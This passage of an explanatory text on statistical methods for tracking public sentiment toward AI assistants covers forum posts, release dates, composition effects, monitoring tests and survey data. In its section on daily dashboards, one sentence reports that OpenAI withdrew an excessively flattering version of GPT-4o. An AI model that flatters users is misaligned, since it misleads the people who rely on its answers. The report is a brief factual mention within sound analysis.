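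Sentiment can shift before the official date of a change if people anticipate it. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits before it released Claude 4.1, so some complaints about the limits fall in the "before" period and make the jump at the release look smaller. Leaving out the weeks between an announcement and a release reduces this problem.

Finally, a more ordinary value tends to follow an extreme one, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. *In the mood* (Charlton, Singleton and Greetham, 2016) compared the average sentiment of 18 Twitter communities in autumn 2014 with that in early 2015. In 16 of them, sentiment moved towards the same moderate value. The researchers suggest that outside events had stirred up extreme feelings that then faded. The five communities they had chosen for their extreme sentiment all moved towards the middle, and they point out that choosing them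 this way made such a move more likely.

The same thing can happen when a company releases a new model in response to complaints. Anthropic released Claude 4.5 after a period of many complaints about Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after a similar period for ChatGPT. In both cases, complaints would probably have declined somewhat even without a new model.

### Placebo dates and comparison series

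A *placebo date* is a date on which nothing relevant happened. The analyst runs the same regression on many such dates and counts how often it produces a jump at least as large as the real one. If 2 of 40 placebo dates do, the p-value is (2 + 1) ÷ (40 + 1), or 0.07, as in a permutation test. Because the placebo jumps come from the real series, they reflect its autocorrelation. But ChatGPT has an event every three weeks, so few dates can serve as placebos. The periods around neighbouring placebo dates also overlap, so 40 dates provide less information than 40 independent trials.

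A *comparison series* measures sentiment over the same weeks toward something the release shouldn't have affected, such as another assistant. The analyst subtracts one series from the other and runs the regression on the difference. Anything that shifts both series equally, such as a change in Reddit's moderation or a mistake in the labelling model, then cancels out.

Claude seems an obvious comparison for GPT-5, because Anthropic had released Claude 4.1 two days earlier. In the published results, which cover nearly the same weeks for both companies, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points for OpenAI and 6.4 points for Anthropic, a difference of 3.9 points. If posts from the same day have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of that difference is about 2.0 points, and the GPT-5 backlash, the strongest result in the study, is no longer significant.

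That conclusion would be wrong, because the performance bug and usage limits were raising Claude's negative share in the same weeks. A comparison series has to be unaffected by the release and free of shocks of its own. Google is a better candidate, since none of its releases in the study fell within 46 days of GPT-5. Even then, unhappy ChatGPT users might move to Gemini's forums and praise it there, which would make the gap too large. Using several comparison series makes the result depend less on events at any one company.

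### The GPT-5 update on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied an interrupted time series analysis to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum of more than 75,000 members about romantic relationships with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. They scored the words in 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments with a lexicon that rates *valence* (how pleasant a word is) and *dominance* (how much control it suggests). They averaged the scores by day and set the break at 7 August 2025.

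The immediate jump was small, but the slopes for valence and dominance both reversed. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day. On the lexicon's scale from 0 to 1, that is a fall of 0.033 over 100 days, which leaves valence 0.05 lower than if the old trend had continued. Dominance had been rising by 0.00004 a day and then fell by 0.00015 a day. Posts reacting to model changes took up a growing share of discussion, while posts sharing creative prompts and images became much less common.

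Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 may have made the community's discussion more negative and disempowered. They also interviewed 13 people with AI companions, several of whom described the update as a serious disruption, so it plausibly hurt people. The time series is much weaker evidence than the interviews, for three reasons.

The mix of posts in the sample changes over time. Reddit's API returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so the researchers combined the "Top" list (the highest-scoring posts) with the "New" list, then added other posts by the users they found. They collected the data between October and December 2025, when the "New" list would have included only the latest 1,000 posts, so older posts are more likely to come from the "Top" list. If popular posts are happier than everyday ones, as posts about engagement rings and anniversaries probably are, valence would fall towards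 the end of the series even if the community's mood had stayed the same.

The decline may also have a different cause, such as the late-September dispute over automatic model switching. In a model that allows only one break, a later event would look like a gradual change of slope after 7 August. Threads about the dispute had some of the lowest valence in the study, 1.1 standard deviations below other topics, compared with only 0.3 below for threads about model changes affecting companions' responses. Adding a second possible break at the end of September would show how much of the decline came before the dispute.

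The slopes also lack standard errors. Daily averages from a small forum vary a lot, and a slope of 0.00033 could be many standard errors from zero or less than one. Repeating the test at placebo dates in the months before August would show how often a reversal this large appears when nothing has happened.

The scores also measure tone rather than stance. The lexicon may understate grief because sentences like "I miss my sweet, funny, loving partner" are full of pleasant words.

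### Searching for an unknown break

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know when sentiment changed and wants to find the date. If they pick the week where the graph seems to bend and test for a break there, an ordinary p-value is invalid, because it is calculated as if they had chosen the date without looking at the data. Even a random series has a point where it appears to change most, and testing at that point means using the date most favourable to finding a break.

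A valid search includes the choice of date in the test:

1. Calculate the test statistic for a break at every possible week, leaving out the first and last 15% of the series.
2. Keep the largest value, ignoring the sign.
3. Compare it with the largest values that the same search finds in simulated series without a break.

For a single change of level in a long series, the largest z has to exceed about 2.95, not the usual 1.96, to be significant at 0.05. An analyst who searches for the best date but keeps the 1.96 threshold will find a "significant" break about one time in three when none exists. Autocorrelation makes false breaks more common, because a run of similar weeks looks much like a new level. The simulated series in step 3 should therefore have the same autocorrelation as the real one, which a block bootstrap can provide.

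Choosing the date from the news instead of the graph can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues designed their study after watching the backlash to GPT-5, so they already knew the date was promising. It is also easy to find an explanation for a break afterwards. Charlton and colleagues picked out five sharp daily swings in a Twitter community that discussed Indian politics, read the tweets, and traced the swings to events such as a Mars probe reaching orbit, the festival of Diwali and a terrorist attack in Peshawar. Their explanations are convincing because they read the tweets and didn't rely on matching dates alone. With a ChatGPT event every three weeks, a randomly chosen date will often fall within ten days of one.

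### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues used the data to select break dates, but only from the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases, from the ChatGPT API in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Their 137,154 posts run from December 2022 to November 2025.

The study tracks topics rather than sentiment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find 128 recurring features in the posts, then removed 42 that were generic, rare, or about images and product releases. A language model labelled every post three times for each of the remaining 86, and the researchers used the majority label. They calculated each topic's daily share of posts, left out the first month, and took a 30-day rolling average.

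They fitted a line that can bend at any of the release dates τ₁ to τ₁₂:

share on day t = β₀ + sum over j of γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

Each γⱼ is a change of slope. Unlike a full interrupted time series model, this one has no sudden jumps, and the line is flat until its first bend. The procedure adds bends until another one would improve the fit by less than 1%, then removes any that hardly alter the line. The researchers repeated this procedure on 100 bootstrap samples and called a bend *stable* if it appeared in at least 50 of them.

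Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy and posts about attachment or companionship both began to rise when GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. The trend bent there in 79 of the 100 samples for therapy posts and in 63 for attachment posts. Therapy posts grew from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, while attachment posts grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The two groups are largely separate, as only 364 posts carry both labels.

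Most of the forum moved in the opposite direction, towards treating ChatGPT as an ordinary product. Programming fell from 5.0% of posts to 1.6%, and predictions about AI's future fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% to 26%, while the share reporting that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. This supports one reading of OpenAI's long-run trend, in which complaints replaced neutral questions and praise didn't fall much.

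A topic's growth doesn't show whether people felt better or worse about ChatGPT. Among therapy posts that weren't also about companionship, 20% told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Companionship posts were more than twice as likely as the average post to complain of a recent drop in quality. Attachment to ChatGPT could therefore produce praise in one month and anger in another, as it did when GPT-5 arrived. That week, 1,332 posts complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations, and at least 30% of them involved emotional engagement.

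Smoothing the series over 30 days makes ordinary inference unreliable. Neighbouring values share 29 of their 30 days, so they are almost identical even if the underlying days are independent. The 1,034 smoothed values carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Dai and colleagues allowed for this in their tests of long-run slopes by extending the Newey–West calculation to 30 days, instead of the 6 given by the usual rule. This helps a lot, but the method gives less weight to longer lags, so it captures only about two-thirds of the variance that smoothing creates. That leaves the standard errors roughly 18% too small, or more if the daily values are themselves autocorrelated. A fivefold rise in therapy posts would easily remain significant after a correction, but some borderline results might not. The smoothed series is useful for graphs, but tests should use the unsmoothed daily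 values.

The bootstrap has a different weakness because it resamples posts rather than days. If a viral thread or a news story had prompted a month of posts about AI therapy, that month would reappear in nearly all 100 samples. A stability of 79% shows that the bend doesn't depend on a handful of posts, but it doesn't mean there is a 79% probability that something changed in May 2024. The 50% cut-off also has no known false-alarm rate. With 86 topics and 12 dates there are 1,032 possible bends, and the study reports more than 40 stable ones. Rerunning the procedure with 12 random dates would show how many to expect by chance.

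The rise is well supported, but its exact date is much less so, because the candidate dates came from a fixed list. GPT-4o's neighbours on that list are in January and July 2024, so a bend at any time from about mid-March to late June would probably have been assigned to GPT-4o. That range includes the release of the memory feature, which plausibly made ChatGPT feel more like a companion. Dai and colleagues mention memory and avoid claiming that GPT-4o caused the rise.

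### Checking a dashboard every day

A company that follows sentiment on a dashboard is testing it repeatedly, often without realizing it. Suppose an analyst checks each day whether all the posts since a release differ significantly from those before it. If nothing has changed, one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 checks and about 37% after 100. An analyst who keeps checking will eventually get one. Testing each day's posts separately raises the chance further, to 79% in 30 days.

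An *anytime-valid* test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the analyst looks. Dai and colleagues use one in PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), their system for monitoring r/ChatGPT. The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets every day that a topic's share is above a benchmark, set 5% higher than its past average (a topic with a past share of 4% would have a benchmark of 4.2%). Each day, the gambler's money changes by this factor:

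1 + λ × (today's share − benchmark)

The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier days. If the share hasn't risen above the benchmark, the bets make no money on average. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $10 is then at most 10%, because if it were higher, the gambler could make money on average by stopping at $10. PuLSE therefore raises an alert at $10. With three topics to monitor, it divides the 10% between them, so each gambler has to reach $30.

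If the benchmark is 5% and the daily share settles at 7%, even the largest allowed bets grow the money by 2% a day, so an alert takes 117 days if the threshold is $10 and 172 days if it is $30. If PuLSE had monitored three topics from April 2024, it would have raised an alert about emotional reliance on ChatGPT on 29 October, 169 days after GPT-4o's release. The table gives the alert dates for that topic and four others.

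| Topic | Start of test | Monitoring 1 topic | Monitoring 3 topics | Monitoring 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 Oct 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | September 2023 | 1 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
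| Spirituality and metaphysics | April 2024 | 8 Mar 2025 | 11 Apr 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

The same test can monitor any daily average, including a negative share, but it would be slow to detect a backlash. If the benchmark is 42% and the negative share jumps to 50%, the gambler needs about 30 days to reach $10. A before-and-after test planned for the release date could detect the same shift in about ten days at 180 posts a day. PuLSE is better suited to slow changes that nobody planned to test for, although an analyst can restart its tests on the day of a release.

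Larger bets would give faster alerts, but also more false alarms when the series is autocorrelated. With a benchmark of 5%, λ could be as high as 20 without the gambler ever owing money. The guarantee assumes that today's expected share is no higher than the benchmark, whatever happened on earlier days, and autocorrelation violates that assumption. During a two-week burst of posts about AI therapy, each day's expected share is higher, even if the long-run average hasn't moved. Ten days at 5 points above the benchmark would turn $1 into $1.63 with small bets, but into $58 with a λ of 10, which would set off an alert.

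An alert in October 2024 would have come six months before OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, the episode that brought the issue to wide public attention. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety document in August 2024, and some newspapers were covering AI therapy by late October. The alert would have added evidence that this kind of use was growing among people who post on r/ChatGPT.

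It would also have depended on someone choosing the right topic. Dai and colleagues selected the therapy-related features by hand, when they already knew what had happened. PuLSE's first list of topics, from March 2023, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but that topic captured later therapy posts so poorly that it never raised an alert.

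## Telling changed opinions from a changed set of posters

A rise in complaints can be statistically significant even if nobody has changed their mind, because the people posting in August may not be the ones who posted in July. Suppose a ChatGPT forum consists of enthusiasts, whose posts are negative 30% of the time, and newcomers, whose posts are negative 50% of the time. If newcomers' share of all posts grows from 20% to 60%, the forum's negative share rises from 34% to 42%, even though each group is as critical as before. This 8-point rise is a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from a different mix of people.

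An analyst who can sort posts into groups can measure this effect. Let w be a group's share of all posts and p the share of its posts that are negative. The group contributes w₁p₁ to the forum's negative share in the first period and w₂p₂ in the second. Changing the group's size first and its opinion second splits the difference like this:

w₂p₂ − w₁p₁ = (w₂ − w₁)·p₁ + w₂·(p₂ − p₁)

Changing its opinion first gives a slightly different split:

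w₂p₂ − w₁p₁ = (w₂ − w₁)·p₂ + w₁·(p₂ − p₁)

Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them and add up the results for all groups:

- composition part = sum of (w₂ − w₁) × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2
- within-group part = sum of (p₂ − p₁) × (w₁ + w₂) ÷ 2

| Group | Share of posts | Negative share | Composition part | Within-group part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80% → 40% | 30% → 30% | −12 pp | 0 |
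| Newcomers | 20% → 60% | 50% → 50% | +20 pp | 0 |
| Whole forum | | 34% → 42% | +8 pp | 0 |

Suppose that both groups also become 5 points less negative. The composition part is still +8 and the within-group part is −5, so the forum's negative share rises by 3 points, to 37%, even though both groups are less negative. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*, and it does happen on Reddit. Barbosa and Cosley (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, grouped Reddit users by the year they joined. Between 2007 and 2014, the average comment got shorter, but within each year's group, comments got longer after an initial drop. The overall average fell because newer users, who wrote shorter comments, made up a growing share of the site.

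A composition effect is a real change in what visitors to the forum read. At 42%, they see more complaints, and a release may have attracted the newcomers. The effect needs to be separated out only when the claim is that people changed their minds. The split also depends on how the groups are defined. If the newcomers are a single group that includes both programmers and novelists, a change in the mix of the two would count as a within-group change.

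### When the number of posts jumps

Post counts alone can show when a composition effect is likely. The table combines counts published by Rahimzadeh and colleagues with two assumptions: everyone who was posting before a release kept posting at the same rate, and new posters wrote all the additional posts. The last column shows how much the original posters' negative share would have to change to account for the whole shift if the new posters were exactly as negative as the forum was before the release.

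| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Earlier volume as share of later | Change in negative share | Change needed among original posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | 5% | +16.0 pp | impossible |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | 18% | +8.0 pp | +44 pp |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | 34% | −10.5 pp | −31 pp |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | 83% | +10.3 pp | +12 pp |

Under these assumptions, the original DeepSeek posters wrote only 5% of the later posts. Even if they had gone from never complaining to always complaining, they would have raised the negative share by only about 5 points of the 16-point rise. The other 11 points must come from newcomers who were more critical than the original posters had been. So the rise is poor evidence that DeepSeek's existing users turned against it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues likewise attribute the negativity mainly to "a newly expanded audience".

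This conclusion depends on assuming a constant posting rate. If the original posters wrote five times as often during the excitement, they would account for 26% of the later posts, and the counts could no longer rule out that their opinions had changed.

For Grok 3, a swing of 44 points among existing users is possible but hard to believe. The positive share also rose, by 4.2 points, so the neutral share fell by 12.2. The researchers connect this divided reaction partly to the growth of the discussion and to its politics. Many posts were about Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and his promise of a "truth-seeking" AI. People who come to a forum to argue about Musk are likely to have strong views either way, which would produce this pattern even if earlier posters hadn't changed their views.

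Improvements in sentiment need the same check. The number of posts tripled around the release of Claude 4, and some of the improvement probably came from programmers who had just arrived to use Claude Code.

The GPT-5 release is different because the forums were already busy. The next table converts the published shares into numbers of posts, assuming 40% of posts were negative and 20% positive before the release. These percentages are close to the study's overall averages.

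| Label | Posts before GPT-5 | Posts after GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3,035 | 4,580 | +1,545 |
| Neutral | 3,035 | 3,023 | −12 |
| Positive | 1,518 | 1,503 | −15 |

On these assumptions, the backlash consisted of about 1,500 extra complaints, while the volume of other posts stayed the same. The positive share fell by 3.5 points, but the number of positive posts hardly changed. It therefore seems unlikely that many admirers became critics, unless an equal number of new admirers replaced them.

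The counts don't show who wrote the extra complaints, which may have come from people who had never posted before. According to Dai and colleagues, about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT come from people posting there for the first time. If that proportion held in both periods and the negative share among returning posters stayed the same, the share among first-time posters would have had to rise by about 21 percentage points to produce the whole shift. That is plausible if they had a reason to complain.

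A first-time poster may not be a new user. Someone might have used ChatGPT happily for two years and read the forum without posting, then changed their mind about the product when GPT-4o disappeared and written a first post. The decomposition would count that post as a newcomer's. Comparing new and returning posters therefore shows whether the set of posters changed, but can't establish whether users' opinions did.

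### Who decides to post

A forum's membership can also stay the same while different members post. Dai and colleagues point to earlier research showing that novelty and strong emotion often drive people to post. A change that makes unhappy users angrier, or satisfied users less keen to say so, can therefore shift measured sentiment without changing what anyone thinks of the product.

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and read its forum, and 700 are satisfied while 300 are not. In an ordinary month, a tenth of each group writes a post. After an unpopular release, the dissatisfied users post twice as often, and the satisfied users post half as often, perhaps to avoid an argument.

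| | Satisfied users' posts | Dissatisfied users' posts | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Month after the release | 35 | 60 | 63% |

The negative share more than doubles, although 700 people are still satisfied. The total number of posts falls slightly, from 100 to 95, so a check for sudden growth would miss the change. The number of positive posts is more informative because it halves. For ChatGPT, that number stayed nearly flat around the release of GPT-5, so there is little sign that its admirers stopped posting overall. People who were already dissatisfied could still have posted more.

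Around GPT-5.1, when sentiment partly recovered, the number of OpenAI posts fell by 240, from 5,149 to 4,909. If all 240 missing posts were complaints, and 40% of posts had been negative before, their absence would lower the negative share by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the measured fall of 4.3. But the positive share rose by 3.1 points while the total hardly fell, so the number of positive posts must have grown, which critics posting less can't explain.

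Election polls provide the best evidence of how much a change in who responds can shift the results, because pollsters can interview the same people before and after an event. After the first US presidential debate of 2012, Barack Obama's lead over Mitt Romney seemed to collapse. Pew's polls had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% in September and tied with Romney at 46% in early October. But the share of Pew's respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. Either some people misremembered their 2008 vote, or the October sample contained a smaller share of Obama's 2008 voters.

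*The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, used surveys that people could answer every day on their Xbox consoles. Respondents gave their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. The researchers used *post-stratification*, which reweights groups in a sample to match their shares in the population. When they adjusted only for demographics such as age, sex and education, Obama's support fell by six points after a 2012 debate with Romney. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, it fell by two to three. Only 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way. Most of the apparent swing came from Democrats who temporarily stopped answering the survey.

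The same thing happened in both directions in 2016. YouGov's *Beware the phantom swings* (2016) reports that Donald Trump's supporters were 4% less likely than Hillary Clinton's to take part in its poll after the release of a damaging video of Trump. When the FBI announced an investigation that hurt Clinton, her supporters became 3% less likely to respond.

Forum posts are probably more vulnerable to this than polls, because a pollster invites both sides to answer, while nobody asks satisfied ChatGPT users to post. In a poll, the side with bad news responds less, but on a forum the people with bad news are often customers with complaints, who may post more while the product's admirers post less. Both changes raise the share of negative posts.

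What people post also changes during a big event. Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016), in *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, studied every English tweet that mentioned Obama or Romney in the three months before the 2012 election. The share of these tweets containing a link fell from 62% on the day before the first debate to 12% on the day of the debate, because people had gone from sharing news to commenting. Men's share of the tweets fell by 8 points at the same time. If ChatGPT users do something similar around a release, the neutral share will fall simply because people are reacting instead of sharing articles.

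### The check on Anthropic's subreddits

The fall in the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models could also be a composition effect, because 93% of those posts come from Claude's own forums. The table gives the full results of Rahimzadeh and colleagues' comparison of those forums with other subreddits.

| Posts about Anthropic's models | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
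| In r/ClaudeAI and r/Anthropic | 17,559 | 25.1% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| In other subreddits | 1,342 | 27.0% | 44.3% | 28.7% |

Claude's own forums were more critical than other forums, probably because people go there when the product breaks, so a friendly audience there can't explain Claude's overall level of sentiment. A move of posts from those forums to others is also unlikely to explain the 14-point fall in the negative share. At these rates, the share would have fallen by only 8 points even if every post about Claude had moved.

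The comparison doesn't rule out a change in who posts within r/ClaudeAI. Suppose half of the posts by people using Claude for conversation are negative, compared with a quarter of the posts by programmers. If programmers' share of posts grew from 10% to 65%, the forum's negative share would fall from 47.5% to about 34%, almost exactly the measured trend, even if neither group changed. The comparison in the table could still look the same, because it pools two years of posts.

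A better test would calculate the trend separately for posts about coding and for all other posts. If both groups became less negative, an influx of programmers couldn't fully explain the change. The trend outside Claude's forums would be a useful second check, but with 1,342 posts over 100 weeks, or about 13 a week, the analyst would have to compare periods of several months.

### Holding the mix of communities constant

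The simplest remedy is to calculate the negative share in each community every week, then average these shares using *fixed weights*. In the opening example, weighting enthusiasts at 80% and newcomers at 20% gives 34% in both periods, so the false rise disappears.

Fixed weights would help most with Google. One forum supplies more than 85% of the posts about OpenAI's models, but the posts about Google's are split between r/GeminiAI (36%), r/Bard (36%) and r/GoogleGeminiAI (16%). Discussion presumably moved from r/Bard towards the other two after Google renamed its chatbot in February 2024. If the newer forums were more critical from the start, some of Google's 14.6-point rise in negative posts would come from the move. Fixed weights would remove that part of the rise. But a forum that didn't exist in 2023 has no share of negative posts to average for that year, so the analyst would have to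 start the series later or merge the forums.

Fixed weights correct only for the groups the analyst has defined. In the Xbox surveys, more than half of the swing that remained after adjusting for demographics came from differences in party and past vote, because demographics were too weakly related to whether Democrats felt like answering. For an assistant, the equivalent of party is the user's earlier attitude. The analyst could sort posters into admirers, critics and others by what they wrote before July 2025, and keep the proportions constant when comparing July with August. Sorting people by their August posts instead would hide a real change of mind, because those who had changed would move into a different group.

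About half of r/ChatGPT's posts come from people who hadn't posted there before, so this would leave out a large part of the forum. Some of those people will have written about AI in other subreddits, which a Reddit-wide archive could reveal. The rest need their own category, and a change within that category could still come from different people posting. Bots and deletions can also alter the apparent mix of posters, which is another reason to handle them the same way in both periods.

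### Following the same users

A *panel* follows the same people over time. Survey panels are expensive and must be set up in advance, but Diaz and colleagues point out that a researcher can assemble one from social media posts after the event. For GPT-5, the analyst would find everyone who posted about ChatGPT in the weeks both before and after the release, and compare each person's earlier and later posts.

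A regression with *user fixed effects* does this for a whole dataset at once:

negative = αᵢ + β × after + error

Here *negative* is 1 for a negative post and 0 for any other, and *after* is 1 for posts written after the release. Each user i has a separate αᵢ for how often that person complains in general. The coefficient β is the average change within users. A habitual critic who arrives in August raises the forum's negative share but not β, because the critic's αᵢ accounts for the complaints. Someone who posted only before the release, or only after it, has no effect on β.

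That is a serious limitation on r/ChatGPT, where only about one in five users in the three-year study posted more than once, and far fewer would have posted both before and after any particular release. Suppose 300 people had posted once before GPT-5 and once after. If 40% of the posts were negative and each person's two posts had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of β would be 2.8 points. The panel could reliably detect a change of about 8 points, so it could pick up a backlash the size of GPT-5's but would be too small for most other releases. Including comments would make the panel larger.

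People who post repeatedly are also unusual. Barbosa and Cosley found that long-lasting Reddit users were more active from the start than those who soon left, and wrote shorter comments. *Rising tides or rising stars?* (2013) followed a panel of politically engaged Twitter users through the 2012 campaign, and notes that people who had tweeted during all four debates were more likely to be in its sample than people who had tweeted during one. The busiest 10% of users wrote 70% of the tweets that Diaz and colleagues studied. An analyst should therefore give each member of a panel equal weight, or a few very active posters will determine the result.

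A panel may miss the users whose opinion falls furthest, because someone who cancels ChatGPT in disgust and never returns to the forum has no later post to compare. The panel can therefore understate a backlash, while sentiment measured across all the forum's posts may exaggerate it.

Panels and fixed effects correct for satisfied users falling silent if each person's posts reflect a steady opinion. They don't help when people choose which of their experiences to post about. Suppose Claude fails a programmer in one session out of ten every month. In July the programmer posts about a success. In August, with the forum full of complaints, the programmer posts about a failure. This would look like a change of mind in the panel data, even though Claude's failure rate, and perhaps the programmer's opinion, stayed the same. Only asking the programmer could show whether the opinion had changed.

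### Differences between platforms

The same assistant can appear popular on one site and hated on another. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos, found that their creators "adopt" AI more than they resist it. On Bluesky, enthusiasm about AI seems rare.

The evidence on Bluesky comes mainly from a forum post by Brooks and Dupuis (2025), *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*. They used Bluesky to represent the American left and Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, to represent the right. They collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, filtered them for relevance, and used GPT-5 to extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each site. They report that GPT-5 classified 64% of Bluesky's claims as "very negative", compared with 15% of Truth Social's.

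A reader, Jonny Spicer, objected that the accompanying graph didn't match. On Spicer's reading, it showed that 64% of Bluesky's claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% *very* negative, and that very negative claims were more common on Truth Social. Dupuis replied that this was a good point and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but didn't give corrected figures. Dupuis remained much more confident that positive claims about AI were nearly absent from Bluesky.

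Neither percentage is safe to quote as a measure of "very negative" claims. If Spicer read the graph correctly, 79% of Bluesky's claims were negative to some degree, so the conclusion that Bluesky is mostly hostile to AI still holds, but the conclusion about which site is more extreme is reversed. Brooks and Dupuis also filtered the Bluesky posts more heavily, which may explain some of the difference. Their data are a snapshot of opinions about AI in general, so they can't show whether opinions of any assistant changed on either site.

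### When users move between platforms

The number of AI critics on a site may also grow because critics move there from other sites. *User Migration and Community Conflict Surrounding Generative AI* (Chen, Chujyo and colleagues) studies how supporters and opponents of generative AI interact on Bluesky. Its abstract describes a growing number of critics on X and cites reports that some have moved to Bluesky. The abstract doesn't give the number who moved, so the size of any effect on either site is unknown.

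Suppose X has 1,000 people posting about AI, 400 of them critics, and Bluesky has 100, 50 of them critics. Then 150 critics leave X for Bluesky.

| | Critics before | Critics after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 250 of 850 (29%) |
| Bluesky | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Both sites | 450 of 1,100 (41%) | 450 of 1,100 (41%) |

If critics of AI move from X to Bluesky, a researcher with data only from X would report that opinion of AI had improved, while one with data only from Bluesky would report that it had fallen sharply. Using the other site as a comparison would increase the error, because the move shifts average sentiment on the two sites in opposite directions.

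Measuring real migration requires matching people's accounts on both sites. Jeong, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon*, did this for 10,011 people who joined Mastodon around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter. They looked for Mastodon usernames in Twitter display names and for Twitter links in Mastodon profiles. This method misses people who moved without advertising both accounts.

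The researchers distinguish *permanent migration*, where users give up the old account, from *attention migration*, where they keep both accounts but become inactive on one. By the end of the ten-week study, more people were shifting their attention back to Twitter than towards Mastodon. If AI's critics behave the same way, a dip in criticism on X could reverse within weeks as they come back. People who post the same complaint on both sites would also be counted twice in a combined total.

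### Pooling platforms

Combining several sites into one series can create a trend that doesn't exist on any of them. Suppose that 35% of posts about ChatGPT on X and 70% of those on Bluesky are negative, and that neither figure ever changes. If an analyst collects 10,000 posts from the two sites every quarter, and more of them come from Bluesky each time, the negative share of the combined sample will rise.

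| Quarter | Posts from X | Posts from Bluesky | Pooled negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 38.5% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 49.0% |

The pooled share rises 3.5 points every quarter. With this many posts, any standard test would find the trend highly significant, yet it could arise without any release or news event. The analyst might not know that the mix had changed, since a monitoring company can add a site to its feed without telling its customers.

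Pooled results are common in research on AI. For example, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues analysed 21,773 items about language models in health for *AI as We Describe It* (2025). The items came from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit between December 2022 and December 2024. They found that the tone was generally positive and became more positive over time, and that it varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in professional outlets. Before concluding from such a rise that people had come to like these models more, a reader would want to see it within each of the five channels, or in an average that gave each channel a constant weight.

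Constant weights remove the false trend in the table. Weighting X and Bluesky equally in every quarter gives a negative share of 52.5% throughout, and weighting them 90% and 10% gives 38.5% throughout, so the weights affect the level but not the change. When the sites move in different directions, the weights affect the change too. If the negative share falls by 6 points on X and rises by 6 on Bluesky, equal weights show no change, while 90/10 weights show a fall of 4.8 points. Both averages are correct, but neither shows the rise on Bluesky, so it is better to plot a separate line for each site.

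## Inferring public attitudes from platform data

Even if an analyst holds the mix of posters and platforms constant, the result describes only people who post. Extending it to ChatGPT's users or to the public requires an assumption about how posters differ from everyone else, and a slightly wrong assumption can cause a very large error.

### Four populations

The claim that people have turned against ChatGPT could be about those who post about it, all users of the platform, all ChatGPT users, or all adults.

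Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 25% ever use Reddit and 18% ever use X.

| Group of US adults | Ever use Reddit | Ever use X |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 18% |
| Ages 18–29 | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 35% | 20% |
| Ages 50–64 | 18% | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 6% | 7% |
| Men | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 23% | 14% |
| High school or less | 12% | 14% |
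| College graduates | 36% | 22% |

Chatbots reach more people than either site. Pew found that 49% of US adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one daily, according to Good Morning America. The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

Very few people who use chatbots post about them. Dai and colleagues found posts from 89,346 accounts on r/ChatGPT over three years, and put ChatGPT's user base at close to a billion. That is about one poster for every 10,000 users.

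People who use chatbots also have different opinions of AI from people who don't. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health information. The share is 60% among those who feel more excited than concerned about AI, but 21% among those more concerned than excited. The concerned group is 52% of all adults, so it must make up about 32% of those who use chatbots for health and 62% of everyone else.

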